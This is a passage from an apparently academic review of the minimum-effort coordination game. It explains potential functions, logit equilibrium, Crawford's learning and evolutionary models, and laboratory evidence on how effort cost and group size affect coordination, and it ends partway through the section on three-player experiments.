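When noise is very small, nearly everyone in the logit equilibrium chooses the maximum effort if nc, the group size n times the effort cost c, is below 1, and the minimum if it is above 1. A pair can therefore sustain high effort at any cost below 1/2, but a group of sixteen can do so only below 1/16. In the 1990 experiment c was 1/2, so nc was 8 in the largest groups. The threshold comes from a function called the potential, which combines all the players' incentives.

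### One function for everyone's incentives

A potential is a function of all the players' choices. Whenever one player alone changes their choice, it changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. Robert Rosenthal used such a function in 1973 to show that congestion games, where people who share a resource slow one another down, have equilibria in definite choices. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave a general treatment in 1996. Most games have no potential, because the players' separate incentives do not fit into one function. The minimum-effort game has this one:

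V = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c·(e₁ + … + eₙ)

If one player raises their effort, the first term of V changes by the same amount as that player's benefit, and the second changes by that player's extra cost. V also includes the other players' costs, but the player cannot affect those.

When everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential is

V = e − nce = e(1 − nc)

The potential is greatest at the highest effort if nc is below 1 and at the lowest effort if nc is above 1. The players' total payoff is ne(1 − c), which rises with e whenever c is below 1. The two differ because the benefit of a higher minimum enters the total n times, once for each player, but enters the potential only once.

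An example shows why the benefit of a higher minimum should be counted only once when predicting behaviour. Suppose sixteen players with c = 1/2 each raise their effort by one unit, one after another. The first fifteen each lose 0.5 because the minimum has not yet risen. The last raises the minimum and gains 0.5. The movers' own gains add up to −7, which is the change in the potential. The last move also gives every other player a full unit, but that doesn't affect the mover's decision. If the players instead lower their effort by one unit, the first to move loses 0.5 and each of the other fifteen then gains 0.5 by following.

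An ascent therefore takes fifteen costly mistakes, compared with one for a descent. In general, the first n − 1 players to raise their effort lose a total of (n − 1)c before anyone gains, while the first player to lower effort loses 1 − c. The initial loss is larger for the ascent exactly when nc is above 1.

### Efficiency and risk dominance

With two players, the potential gives the same answer as risk dominance, which favours low effort when c is above 1/2. Goeree and Holt note that the two criteria agree in every symmetric game with two players and two choices. For larger games, there is no consensus on how to extend risk dominance.

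One possible extension uses the best reply to a group of coin-flippers, who each choose high effort with probability 1/2. That reply is high effort only if c is below (1/2)^(n−1). The potential's threshold of 1/n corresponds instead to the beliefs of a player who thinks that the others all choose high effort with the same probability p, and who treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that all the others choose high effort is then the average of p^(n−1), which is 1/n. With three players and c = 0.3, the potential favours high effort even though low effort is the better reply to coin-flippers. With sixteen players, high effort is the better reply to coin-flippers only if c is below 1/32,768.

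Ui shows in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that equilibria that maximise a potential are generically robust, which is a reason to select them. An equilibrium is robust if every game of incomplete information whose payoffs are almost always those of the original game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Asheim and Yoo find that both high and low effort can survive when players have independent private types. The two results are compatible because robustness also covers games in which players' information is correlated.

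However, the potential is a poor guide to what is good for the group. Suppose there are two players, c = 1/4, and each unit of one player's effort also reduced the other's payoff by one unit. Neither player's own incentives would change, so the potential would still be greatest at the highest effort. But at a common effort e, each player would earn e(1 − 1/4) − e, or −e/4, so both would be better off if they both chose 0.

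In the large groups of the 1990 experiment, nc was 0 when effort was free and between 7 and 8 otherwise. Goeree and Holt call these values rather extreme compared with the critical value of 1, and suggest that this may be why efforts changed so much between the two treatments. In the pairs, nc was exactly 1, so the potential was the same at every common effort level, and the efforts of re-matched pairs varied a lot.

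### Adding a reward for randomness

A potential alone leads to equilibria in which players make no errors. To allow for noise, Anderson and colleagues add entropy, which measures how spread out a player's choices are. The entropy of a density f is −∫f ln f, which is largest when every effort is equally likely. The stochastic potential is the expected value of V plus μ times the sum of the players' entropies.

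With two options, it takes one line to get from entropy to logit response. Let D be the extra expected payoff from high effort, and let a player choose high effort with probability p. The part of the stochastic potential that depends on p is

pD − μ[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Its slope is D − μ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p = 1/(1 + exp(−D/μ)). This is the logit formula.

With continuous effort from 0 to a maximum, suppose all n players choose from the same distribution F. The chance that all of them choose more than e is (1 − F)^n, and the expected minimum is the area under that curve. The stochastic potential is therefore

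∫[(1 − F)^n − nc(1 − F) − nμf ln f] de

At a maximum, a slight change in the shape of F makes no difference to the total. By the standard rule for problems of this kind, this requires

−n(1 − F)^(n−1) + nc + nμf′/f = 0

Dividing by n and rearranging gives μf′ = f[(1 − F)^(n−1) − c], the logit equation of the previous section.

The condition also holds at a minimum, so a logit equilibrium need not be a peak of the stochastic potential. The game with two effort levels has equilibria at both peaks and minima. The table gives the stochastic potential at each solution found earlier for c = 1/4 and μ = 0.2, relative to its value when everyone is certain to choose low effort.

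| Group size n | nc | Low solution | Middle solution | High solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.024 |

The middle solutions, which are the tipping points, lie in a dip between two peaks. The high solution has the higher peak in a group of three, but the low solution's peak is much higher in a group of four. With four players, nc is exactly 1, so the potential alone is the same for all-high and all-low effort. Noise favours the low solution because choices are more random there. Nearly a quarter of players still choose high effort at the low solution, while 4% choose low effort at the high solution.

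### When the noise almost disappears

As μ approaches 0, entropy matters less and the distribution concentrates where the potential is greatest. With continuous effort, everyone in the limit chooses the maximum if nc is below 1 and the minimum if nc is above 1. Anderson and colleagues (2001) describe this result as analogous to the risk-dominant outcome in a two-player, two-choice game.

At nc = 1 every common effort has the same potential, and Yi reports that the limit is then the maximum effort divided by n. The reason lies in the shape of the density. When noise is small, almost all choices are close to some effort x. Below x, everyone else is nearly certain to choose more, so extra effort returns 1 − c and the density grows at the proportional rate (1 − c)/μ. Above x extra effort is wasted, and the density shrinks at the rate c/μ. At nc = 1 the density is equal at the two ends of the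 range, so the growth up to x has to match the decline after it:

(1 − c)·x = c·(max − x)

This gives x = c·max, which equals max/n. For the 1990 pairs, with efforts from 1 to 7, x is 4. For a group of four with c = 1/4, x is a quarter of the maximum, whereas the peak is at 0.34 when μ is 0.1.

In real groups, effort should fall gradually as nc rises past 1, because the noise levels estimated from laboratory data are significantly above zero. Anderson and colleagues give this as their reason for not focusing on the limit without noise.

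### How imperfect players could get there

Nobody in an experiment computes a stochastic potential. In the 2004 model of noisy directional learning, they only drift towards higher payoffs while random shocks disturb them. The distribution of efforts then follows the Fokker–Planck equation, which physicists use for particles that a force pulls one way while collisions knock them about:

∂F/∂t = −π′(e)·f(e) + μf′(e)

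The left-hand side is the rate at which the share of choices at or below e changes. Where higher effort raises the expected payoff, players move from below e to above it, so the share falls. It falls faster when more players are near e. The last term describes the shocks, which spread choices out as heat spreads through a material.

Adding up the equation over all efforts shows how fast average effort moves:

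(1/n − c) + μ[f(0) − f(max)]

The second part matters only once choices have piled up at one end of the range. Until then, average effort changes at the rate 1/n − c, so it rises if nc is below 1 and falls if nc is above 1. This is because each player in a group of n similar players is the lowest 1/n of the time. The lowest player gains 1 − c per unit by raising their effort, while any other player gains c per unit by lowering it. At c = 1/2, a member of a pair gains by raising effort half the time, and the two incentives cancel. In a group of sixteen, a member gains by raising effort only one-sixteenth of the time, so average effort falls.

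The speed does not depend on the amount of noise, but there must be some. Without noise, players would settle on a common effort level and stay there, because nobody could gain by moving alone. Random shocks keep pushing their effort levels apart, so at any moment one player's effort is the lowest and the others waste whatever effort they make above that level.

Anderson and colleagues prove that the stochastic potential never falls during this process and stops rising only at a logit equilibrium. Since the potential cannot rise forever, the players must settle at such an equilibrium. With continuous effort there is only one equilibrium, so they reach it from any starting point. In games with several, the players' starting distribution determines which one they reach. The proof applies to any game with a potential, including public-goods games with linear payoffs and many models of competition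 between firms.

The model assumes that players' responses are right on average. In the 1990 large groups, most subjects learned only the group minimum. Anyone who had chosen more than the minimum could see that choosing less would have paid better. Those who had chosen the minimum couldn't tell whether others had too, so they didn't know whether raising their own choice alone would have helped. Such feedback probably pushes effort down more than the model assumes, but it can't have been decisive, since effort also fell in the sessions where the experimenters announced every choice.

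### A penalty that vanishes for near misses

In the minimum-effort game, a player who chooses slightly more than the group minimum loses in proportion to the excess. Yi studied a payoff with a different penalty,

a·m − b(m − e)²

where m is the group minimum, a is the value of each unit of it, and b sets the penalty for missing it. Every common effort is still a strict equilibrium and everyone still prefers the higher ones. Yet Yi proves that as noise vanishes, the logit equilibrium approaches the highest effort for *any* number of players. The same holds if m is the median or any other order statistic, meaning the choice at a given rank in the group.

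Yi explains the difference with a pair who choose between effort 1 and the slightly lower effort 1 − Δ. If the other player also chooses 1, the higher effort gains aΔ. If not, it loses bΔ² under the quadratic penalty and bΔ under a linear one. High effort is therefore worthwhile if the other player chooses it with a probability above

- bΔ/(a + bΔ) with the quadratic penalty
- b/(a + b) with the linear penalty.

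As the step Δ shrinks, the quadratic threshold falls to zero, so almost any hope that the partner will go up is enough. The linear threshold stays the same. (In the minimum-effort game it is simply c.)

In a larger group, the probability that *all* the others choose the higher effort must pass the threshold. The table shows how likely each of the others must be to choose it when a is 10 cents and b is 5 cents. Van Huyck and colleagues used these values with a quadratic penalty in a later experiment, published in 1991.

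| Step Δ | Pair, linear | Pair, quadratic | Group of 16, linear | Group of 16, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.06 | 33% | 2.9% | 93% | 79% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 0.5% | 93% | 70% |

The quadratic penalty helps large groups much less than it helps pairs. In a group of sixteen, the step has to be as small as 0.00006 before members need only 50% confidence in one another.

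Group size therefore still matters at any realistic level of noise. Under the quadratic penalty, a player who is the lowest gains a from a little more effort, and any other player loses 2b times their distance above the minimum. Averaging over players, the incentive to raise effort is

a/n − 2b·(average effort − average minimum)

As noise vanishes, the gap between average and minimum effort closes, the second part disappears, and effort rises for any n. With a fixed amount of noise, a larger group has a wider gap but needs a narrower one for effort to rise. At a = 10 and b = 5, the gap must be below 1/n, which is half a unit of effort for a pair and a sixteenth of a unit for a group of sixteen.

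The result for any n therefore depends on keeping the group size fixed as the noise disappears. *On the Convergence of Logit Equilibrium in Order Statistic Games* (Yi, 2006) shows that inefficient outcomes can return if the number of players grows fast enough as the noise falls. The earlier paper has a version for order statistics other than the lowest and highest choice. If n grows faster than the square of 1/μ, players end up behaving as if they had no influence on the group's result and only tried to match it. When the statistic is below the median, they fall to the lowest effort because they are trying to match a number that is usually below their own average.

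### When effort comes in steps

Experimenters usually offer a limited number of effort levels, and the size of the steps between them seems to matter. In the 1991 experiment, groups of nine chose from seven levels, and the median determined everyone's payoff. The groups stayed at their first-round median, usually 4 or 5, although the logit limit with continuous effort is 7. Yi calculates that moving up one step was worthwhile only if each of the other players had more than a 39% chance of doing the same. With 101 levels over the same range, the threshold would have been 17%.

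In 1996 Van Huyck, Battalio and Frederick Rankin ran games with 101 effort levels. Half of the 36 groups reached the highest level, counting two that were still moving toward it. Yi compares their success with how likely others must be to raise their effort for a player to benefit from doing the same.

| Choice that sets the payoff | Probability needed | Groups that reached the top |
|---|---|---|
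| Fourth-lowest of 5 | 0.7% | 6 of 8 |
| Fourth-lowest of 7 | 10% | 6 of 10 |
| Second-lowest of 5 | 21% | 4 of 8 |
| Second-lowest of 7 | 24% | 2 of 10 |

The ranking matches what Yi's argument implies, but it is only suggestive because each row has just eight or ten groups. In 16 of the 36 groups, the result still depended strongly on where play had started.

Logit equilibrium allows for such dependence when there are finitely many effort levels. At low noise, the stochastic potential has a separate peak near each strict equilibrium, and a group can stay at one of the lower peaks for a long time. The potential determines the group's behaviour only over very long periods. If members of a fixed group revise their choices one at a time, by logit response to what the others are doing, the long-run share of time they spend in any combination of choices is proportional to exp(V/μ). For sixteen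 players with c = 1/2 and efforts from 1 to 7, V is −7 when all choose 1 and −49 when all choose 7, so the group would spend almost no time with everyone choosing 7.

The group could take a very long time to leave the common effort, though. At μ = 0.05, a player at that effort slips down a level about once in 22,000 choices, which is about once in 1,400 rounds for the group. A slip would probably never occur in a ten-round experiment. The collapse in 1990 took fewer than ten rounds, so if this model is right, the players' noise must have been much larger than 0.05.

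### Which payoffs give a group-size effect

The effect also holds when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If effort e costs C(e), the potential at a common effort is e − n·C(e), which is greatest where the cost of one more unit, C′(e), equals 1/n. Suppose C(e) is e²/2 and efforts run from 0 to 1. Everyone would be best off at 1, but the potential is greatest at 1/2 for a pair and at 1/8 for a group of eight. The effort that maximizes the potential now falls gradually as the group grows, instead of dropping suddenly at a threshold.

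It matters that a player in the minimum-effort game loses something by dropping below the others. Goeree and Holt analyse a game in which each of three players receives the *median* effort minus c times their own. At any common effort above the lowest possible, one player can cut their effort to the lowest level without reducing the median, so no such common effort is an equilibrium. The potential is greatest when players randomise between the highest and lowest effort if c is below 3/8, and when all choose the lowest if c is higher. Players hold back in this game partly because they can free-ride, which is impossible in the minimum-effort game.

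The threshold depends above all on wasted effort costing something even when the excess is tiny. In Yi's quadratic game, a small excess costs almost nothing, as might be true of a technical standard that tolerates small deviations. If each unit of effort also carries a fixed cost k, the incentive to raise effort becomes a/n − k as noise vanishes, and the threshold returns. With a at 10 cents and k at 1 cent, groups of more than ten would fall to the lowest effort.

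## Crawford's models of learning with fading uncertainty

Crawford explains the 1990 experiment without assuming permanent noise. In his account, subjects began unsure of what the others would do and drew different conclusions from the same results. By the time experience had brought their expectations together, the large groups had fallen to the lowest effort. Crawford's first explanation of this fall, in 1991, used ideas from evolutionary biology. In 1995 he published a statistical model of learning that he could estimate from the data.

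### Evolutionary stability

The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare mutant with any other strategy gets a lower payoff than the rest of the population when everyone else uses it. Strategies with higher payoffs spread because the animals using them leave more offspring. Thomas Schelling studied a human counterpart, in which people adjust towards whatever currently has a higher payoff.

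Evolutionary stability compares a mutant's payoff with the other players' payoffs after the mutation, while Nash equilibrium compares a deviating player's payoff with what that player would have earned by conforming. The two tests usually agree in a large population, because one mutant hardly affects anyone else's payoff, but they can disagree in the minimum-effort game, where a single player can lower everyone's payoff.

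With the 1990 payoffs, sixteen players who all choose 7 earn $1.30 each. If one of them switches to 6, that is a mistake, because the player's own pay falls to $1.20. But the other fifteen now earn only $1.10, so the player who switched is the best paid. If people imitate success, the others will follow, and the same thing can then happen at 6, at 5 and so on. The decline stops at effort 1, where nobody can go lower and anyone who goes higher earns less than the rest. Crawford calls this beggar-thy-neighbour selection, and it makes effort 1 the only evolutionarily stable choice.

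The result is different if the same sixteen people meet in random pairs. A player who drops from 7 to 6 now hurts one partner instead of fifteen others. This mutant earns $1.20 while the others average $1.29, so the mutation dies out. At any common effort, such mutations die out if the population is larger than 2 + c/(1 − c), which is 3 at c = 1/2. All seven effort levels are therefore stable when people in the experiment's populations of 14 to 16 meet in pairs.

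When players in the stag hunt are paired at random, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff whenever more than half the population does it, so a population that starts with 60% stag hunters moves towards everyone hunting stag. When the whole population has to hunt together, however, a single rabbit hunter reduces the payoff to hunting stag from 2 to 0, so everyone ends up hunting rabbits unless everyone starts by hunting stag.

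Crawford traces the difference to this sudden drop. He proved that in a large population, every strict equilibrium in which all players choose alike is evolutionarily stable if payoffs change continuously with the share of the population choosing each strategy. The minimum-effort game violates this condition at every common effort except the lowest. If the group median determines payoffs instead, one player can't move it, and every common effort is stable. That agrees with the 1991 experiment, where groups of nine stayed at their first-round median.

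Evolutionary stability therefore matches the final outcomes in large groups, re-matched pairs and median games, but it can't explain a gradual effect of group size. When everyone plays one game together, only the lowest effort is stable, for any group size and any positive effort cost. This implies that a group of sixteen with c = 0.01 should end at the lowest effort, although nc is only 0.16 and the logit equilibrium with little noise would be near the maximum. Stability also depends on details that probably have little effect on how people behave. If the stag hunt could succeed with a few hunters missing, everyone hunting stag would become stable, yet Crawford thinks few analysts would expect subjects to behave very differently.

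### Why the minimum would stay where it started

Unlike a mutant animal, a laboratory subject chooses a strategy, and an intelligent player has no obvious reason to leave a common effort of 7 and lose ten cents. Crawford argues that people choose their efforts but not their beliefs. A player who comes to expect a minimum of 6 will deliberately choose 6, so differences in belief can drive the process as mutations do in biology.

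Different initial beliefs alone do not make the minimum fall. Suppose three players open at 3, 5 and 7, and each then moves a quarter of the way towards the last announced minimum. Their next choices are 3, 4.5 and 6, then 3, 4.1 and 5.3. The two higher players approach 3 but never go below it, so the minimum stays at 3. Crawford proved that the same holds for any number of players and any order statistic, as long as people differ only in their first choices. A group of any size would therefore end at the lowest effort chosen in its first round.

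This fits the median groups of 1991, but it is too mechanical for the large groups of 1990. In their first set of rounds, the minimum fell on 9 of the 13 occasions when it was above 1. Each time it fell, at least one player must have chosen a number below the last announced minimum.

Such overshooting can be rare and still have a large effect. If each of fourteen players above the minimum has a probability z of going below it in the next round, the minimum falls with probability

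1 − (1 − z)¹⁴

The chance that the minimum falls is 13% when z is 1%, 51% when z is 5%, and 69%, the rate in the experiment, when z is 8%. In a pair, at most one player is above the minimum, so a z of 8% would lower it only 8% of the time. The minimum rises only if every player at the minimum goes up and nobody else comes down to it, which happened once in 102 rounds.

### How players learn in the 1995 model

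The 1995 model lets players go on differing after the first round. Counting rounds from 0, a player opens with

x(0) = α₀ + ζ(0)

where α₀ is the average opening effort and ζ(0) is the player's personal departure from it. In every later round the player chooses

x(t) = (1 − β)·x(t − 1) + β·y(t − 1) + ζ(t)

where y(t − 1) is the group statistic from the round before, which in this game is the minimum. The player moves a fraction β of the way towards it and adds a new personal shock ζ(t). If β is 0.25, a player at 6 who hears that the minimum was 2 moves to 5, and a shock of −0.5 makes the choice 4.5.

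Crawford interprets the rule, which looks like sluggish adjustment, as full adjustment to a forecast based only partly on the latest announcement. A player with β = 1 expects the last result to repeat. If β instead shrinks from round to round in the right proportion, the player is averaging all the results so far, which game theorists call fictitious play.

The shocks average zero and are independent across players, so people can coordinate only by responding to the announcements. The variance of the shocks measures strategic uncertainty. Crawford let it differ from round to round when he estimated the model, and found that it started high and declined gradually towards zero.

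Each player in this model makes the best reply to their own forecast, and the shocks represent differences between players' forecasts, not errors in the logit sense. The effort cost therefore drops out of the rule, as in other theories of exact best replies. Cost can affect play only by changing α₀, β or the shocks, and the model contains no theory of how it would.

In a rival model by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, players repeat choices that have paid well for them, without working out best replies. Crawford reports that players in this model adjust about ten times too slowly to fit these experiments, whose subjects seemed to understand that they should match the group statistic.

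### From personal shocks to the group's effort

The two equations have an exact solution. Let z(t) be a player's accumulated shocks: in each round a fraction 1 − β of the old total survives, and the new shock is added to it. Let f(t) be the lowest z(t) in the group. Then

x(t) = α₀ + β·[f(0) + … + f(t − 1)] + z(t)

y(t) = α₀ + β·[f(0) + … + f(t − 1)] + f(t)

The first two terms are the same for every player, and only z(t) differs between players. The solution separates the shared terms from z(t) because adding the same amount to everyone's effort raises the minimum by that amount.

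The sum in brackets explains why early uncertainty has lasting effects. A shock gradually fades from the effort of the player who received it. But if it sets the minimum, the other players move towards that minimum, and the shared part of everyone's effort shifts permanently by β·f(t). These shifts are mostly downward, since the lowest of several draws with mean zero is usually negative.

To find the average outcome, let σ(t) be the standard deviation of z(t) across players. The lowest z(t) then averages σ(t)·m_n, where m_n is the expected standardised minimum, the average lowest value among n draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Crawford treats the accumulated shocks as normally distributed, which makes m_n the same in every round. As uncertainty fades, average effort and the average minimum both approach

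α₀ + β·S·m_n

where S is the sum of σ(t) over all rounds. It is large if players start far apart or take a long time to agree. The second term is the drift, the movement of group effort that uncertainty causes during learning.

### The formula for large and small groups

For the large groups of 1990, Crawford estimated α₀ at 5.45 and β at 0.25. The data do not pin down S very well, but he considers a value below 10 highly unlikely. With fifteen players m_n is −1.74, so the average final effort is at most

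5.45 − 0.25 × 10 × 1.74 = 1.10

on a scale from 1 to 7. Crawford also ran simulations of the large-group game, and effort fell to the lowest level in 500 out of 500.

We can apply the formula to other group sizes if we assume that α₀, β and S stay the same. For example, S is 10 if the standard deviation starts at 1.5 in the first round, about the spread of actual opening choices in the large groups, and falls by 15% in each later round.

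| Group size n | m_n | Average first-round minimum | Average final effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | 4.60 | 4.04 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 3.71 | 2.54 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 3.14 | 1.60 |
| 15 | −1.74 | 2.84 | 1.10 |

All the groups start with the same average effort, 5.45. A larger group has a lower first-round minimum even though its members behave no differently, and they then converge towards that minimum. New shocks meanwhile lower the minimum by 0.6 in a pair and 1.7 in a group of fifteen. About three-fifths of the final gap between these two sizes was already present in the first-round minimum, so learning quickly would help a large group only up to a point. If all shocks stopped after the first round, fifteen players would still end at 2.84.

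The results are sensitive to S. At S = 15, the formula gives 3.3 for a pair and 1.1 for a group of five, and groups of ten or more reach the bottom of the scale.

Crawford's models are much less sensitive to adding members to a group that is already large. For a hundred players m_n is about −2.5, only 4.4 times its value for a pair, so the drift would be the same in both groups if S were 4.4 times smaller in the larger one. In the two-level game with independent errors, the error rate must be roughly 99 times lower to keep high effort worthwhile when a pair grows to a hundred. This comparison assumes a normal distribution, and the lowest draw falls faster as the group grows if a few people hold very different beliefs from the rest.

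The row for pairs is only an illustration, because the learning rule assumes that players ignore their own influence on the minimum. This was reasonable in the large groups, where one subject alone had the lowest effort in just 10 of the first 70 rounds with costly effort, and in none of the 32 after the cost returned. In a pair, however, a player who chose 3 and learns that the minimum was 3 knows that the partner may well have chosen more, and so has a reason to try 4. Subjects in re-matched pairs behaved this way. Crawford reports that those at their pair's minimum raised their effort by an average of 1.1 in the next round, while those above it lowered theirs by 1.0. These changes almost cancelled out, so efforts in the pairs did not drift down. The assumption is also questionable in a group of five.

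The theory also doesn't guarantee that α₀, β and S stay the same when the group grows. Crawford notes that players could rationally expect effort 7 in every group with an even number of members and effort 1 in every group with an odd number, because their expectations would prove correct. We know only from experience that people don't do this.

### Changing partners and the population median

For re-matched pairs, Crawford looks at each player's choice before the partners meet. As in the logit condition for a pair, one more unit of effort is worth making as long as the share of the population choosing more exceeds c, so at c = 1/2 the best choice is the population median. The median of symmetric shocks averages zero, so average effort should not drift from α₀, estimated at 4.30 for this treatment. The pairs also converged very slowly. Players saw only their own pair's minimum, which is a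 noisy guide to the population median.

With changing partners, the same reasoning does make effort depend on its cost. Players would aim for the 75th percentile of the population's efforts at c = 1/4, so effort would drift up, and for the 25th at c = 3/4, so it would drift down. This happens only if players learn about the population as a whole instead of just matching the last effort they saw.

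Drift also helped raise effort in a third experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, published in 1993. In each round, eighteen subjects bid for nine places in a median game. In all eight groups, the price rose until players could recover it only at effort 7, and all of them chose 7 within three to five rounds. None of the six groups that played the same game without an auction reached the efficient outcome.

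Crawford and Bruno Broseta trace part of the difference to who won the places. The nine highest bidders are the nine most optimistic of the eighteen players, and their median is the fifth-highest of all eighteen. The auction therefore worked roughly as if the 75th percentile of the whole group set the payoff, which makes drift positive. They attribute about half the improvement to this drift and the other half to what players inferred from the price, since someone who pays that much for a place presumably intends to choose 7.

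An auction would probably help less in a minimum-effort game. By the same approximation, the lowest of the nine winners is the ninth-highest of the eighteen, close to the median, so selecting optimists would roughly cancel the downward drift but not reverse it. Crawford likewise warns that moderate competition for places may not be enough in large minimum-effort groups.

### Lock-in

Efforts stop changing once the shocks have faded. Crawford proved that if the variances of the shocks have a finite sum over all future rounds, efforts converge with probability 1 to some common level. For example, if the variance in round t is proportional to 1/t^λ, the sum is finite when λ is above 1. In all but one treatment, the estimated variances fell fast enough for efforts to converge.

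The model gives a probability for each final effort because the result depends on which players happen to have which shocks early on. In large minimum-effort groups, the downward drift is so strong that nearly every history ends at effort 1. In median games there is no drift, and history matters a great deal. All twelve median groups in Crawford's data ended at their first-round median, but this was partly luck, since his estimates attribute only 46% to 81% of the variation in final medians to the first round.

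A change in the rules can move a group off the level it has settled on. Three groups in the 1991 experiment played a median game, then a version in which anyone who missed the median earned nothing, and then the first game again. One group settled at 4 in the first game and another at 5. Both moved to 7 in the second game and stayed there in the third. The remaining group stayed at 5 throughout. Crawford suggests that the change helped enough subjects try for a better outcome at the same time.

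### Models in which mutations never stop

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published models in which players usually move towards best replies but choose at random with a small fixed probability. These random choices, called mutations, never stop, so the population keeps moving between equilibria. As the probability of a mutation approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time at the equilibria that are hardest to leave and easiest to reach. Crawford calls these the long-run equilibria.

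You can find them by counting mutations. The table gives the counts for fifteen players who treat the group statistic as given. The last column shows the average wait for a fall if each player drops below the common effort by mistake 1% of the time.

| Choice that sets the payoff | Mistakes needed to lower it | Mistakes needed to raise it | Average wait for a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 15 | 7 rounds |
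| Second-lowest | 2 | 14 | 100 rounds |
| Seventh-lowest | 7 | 9 | 17 billion rounds |
| Median | 8 | 8 | 1.7 trillion rounds |

For any order statistic below the median, it takes fewer mistakes to lower the common effort than to raise it. So as mistakes become rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the lowest effort, whatever the size of the group. For order statistics above the median, it spends nearly all its time at the highest effort, and for the median itself, every common effort still has some probability. Crawford credits Jack Robles with the complete analysis for these games.

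The prediction is right for the large groups of 1990, and with no upward or downward pull at the median, it is also consistent with the median groups. But it doesn't distinguish between the lowest and the seventh-lowest of fifteen, although the lowest would take a few rounds to fall and the seventh-lowest would take longer than any experiment could last. The long-run analysis also leaves out the effect of group size on how quickly the minimum falls. With a 1% error rate, the minimum falls about once in 20 rounds in a group of five, compared with once in 7 in a group of fifteen.

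Effort cost has no effect either, because every mistake is equally likely, however much it lowers the player's payoff. In Anderson and colleagues' model of noisy directional learning, mistakes that lower the payoff more are rarer, so a large group can still sustain high effort if c is below 1/n. The choice between these assumptions matters a lot. Crawford cites a result by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that any strict equilibrium can be the long-run one if mutation rates may differ between situations and are chosen suitably.

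### Fading uncertainty or lasting noise

Crawford has a related objection to the logit equilibrium. He grants that it captures some of the effect of group size but thinks the mechanism is wrong. In his model, all random variation eventually dies out, and a group can lock in far from the logit equilibrium. The median groups are good evidence for this. In the main version of that game, opening choices ranged from 3 to 7, and within ten rounds nearly everyone in each group was choosing the same number. No single value of μ describes both the wide spread at the start and the near-unanimity at the end.

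Part of the case for the logit equilibrium is that it has only one free parameter, which Goeree and Holt estimated from two-player games and then used to predict effort in three-player games. Crawford's learning model needs an average opening effort, an adjustment rate and a series of variances, which he estimated separately for each treatment. He accepts this dependence on data as unavoidable, since players with the same role and information can still hold different beliefs, and no theory of the game alone can determine how much those beliefs differ. But it means his formula cannot forecast effort in a new situation until someone has measured how people behave in it. The logit equilibrium can at least forecast average effort without those measurements, if the noise is similar to that in earlier games, and it explains why players would respond to the effort cost.

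Each model suits the kind of group it was meant to describe. Anderson and colleagues point out that when partners keep changing, what a player observes still varies even after the population's behaviour has settled. Crawford agrees that randomness can last if every round brings new uncertainty or if players continually enter and leave. The logit equilibrium is therefore the more convincing description of populations that keep mixing. Lock-in is more convincing for the fixed large groups in the 1990 experiments, because their members had a good chance to learn what to expect from one another.

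## Laboratory tests of effort cost and group size

The 1990 experiment did not show how people respond to different effort costs between 0 and 1. Goeree and Holt tested this with pairs, estimated the noise parameter μ from the results, and used the estimate to predict behaviour in groups of three. They correctly predicted the direction of the effects, but effort often ended up closer to the top or bottom of the range than predicted. Other experimenters have since found larger groups that coordinate much better than the logit equilibrium implies.

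### Pairs at two effort costs

Goeree and Holt ran six sessions at the University of Virginia, each with ten economics students. In each of ten rounds they paired the students at random, and each student chose an effort between 110 and 170. The payoff in cents was the lower of the two efforts minus c times the student's own effort. Three sessions used c = 1/4 and three used c = 3/4. After each round, students learned their own earnings and their partner's choice. Goeree and Holt put no numerical examples in the instructions and chose a range without numbers such as 50 and 100, because a prominent number might have attracted choices.

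At c = 3/4, two students who both chose 170 earned 42.5 cents each, and two who both chose 110 earned 27.5. A student who chose 170 against a partner's 110 lost 17.5 cents. At c = 1/4, a student who chose 170 against a partner's 110 earned 67.5 cents.

First-round choices covered the whole range and did not differ significantly between the two cost treatments or from a uniform distribution. By the fifth round, the treatment averages had clearly separated. In the last three rounds, every choice at c = 1/4 was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every choice at c = 3/4 was below it. If cost had no effect, the three low-cost sessions would all rank above the three high-cost ones only one time in twenty.

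This is evidence against theories in which people only match or imitate what they last saw, since those theories predict the same path of choices at both effort costs. It doesn't by itself favour the logit equilibrium over Crawford's account, in which players with changing partners would aim for the 75th percentile of the population's choices at c = 1/4 and the 25th at c = 3/4.

The two accounts differ more about where effort stops. If everyone keeps aiming for the 75th percentile, effort rises for as long as people's choices differ, whereas lasting noise keeps it below the maximum. Goeree and Holt ran two more sessions, this time for twenty rounds, and average effort showed no tendency to approach either end of the range after the sixth or seventh round. That favours lasting noise, although two sessions is a small sample.

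### How much noise?

Goeree and Holt then estimated μ by maximum likelihood from the choices in the last three rounds of the six original sessions, and got 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5. At that level of noise, a player choosing between two options whose expected payoffs differ by 10 cents picks the better one 79% of the time. The table shows average effort in those last three rounds.

| Effort cost c | First session | Second session | Third session | All three | Logit equilibrium, μ = 7.4 |
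|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151 | 166 | 159 | 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131 | 112 | 135 | 126 | 126 |

The overall averages are close to the logit values, but the exact match at c = 3/4 is partly luck, since the three sessions ranged from 112 to 135. Matching each session's average would require a μ of about 1 cent for the session that ended at 112 and about 19 cents for the one that ended at 135. The standard error is therefore probably much too small. It treats the choices as independent, although the students in a session were repeatedly matched with one another and learned from the same people.

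In the session that ended at 112, choices were unusually low in the first three rounds. Goeree and Holt suggest that this made the students more pessimistic about one another. An equilibrium that depends only on n, c and μ cannot capture such an effect.

### Predictions for groups of three

The harder test was to keep μ at 7.4 and predict behaviour in games not used to estimate it. Goeree and Holt ran sessions in which twelve students played the minimum-effort game in groups of three that changed every round. One session used c = 1/10 and another c = 1/2, so nc was 0.3 or 1.5. They also ran four sessions of the three-player game in which the median effort replaces the minimum. The last column gives average effort at the end of each session.

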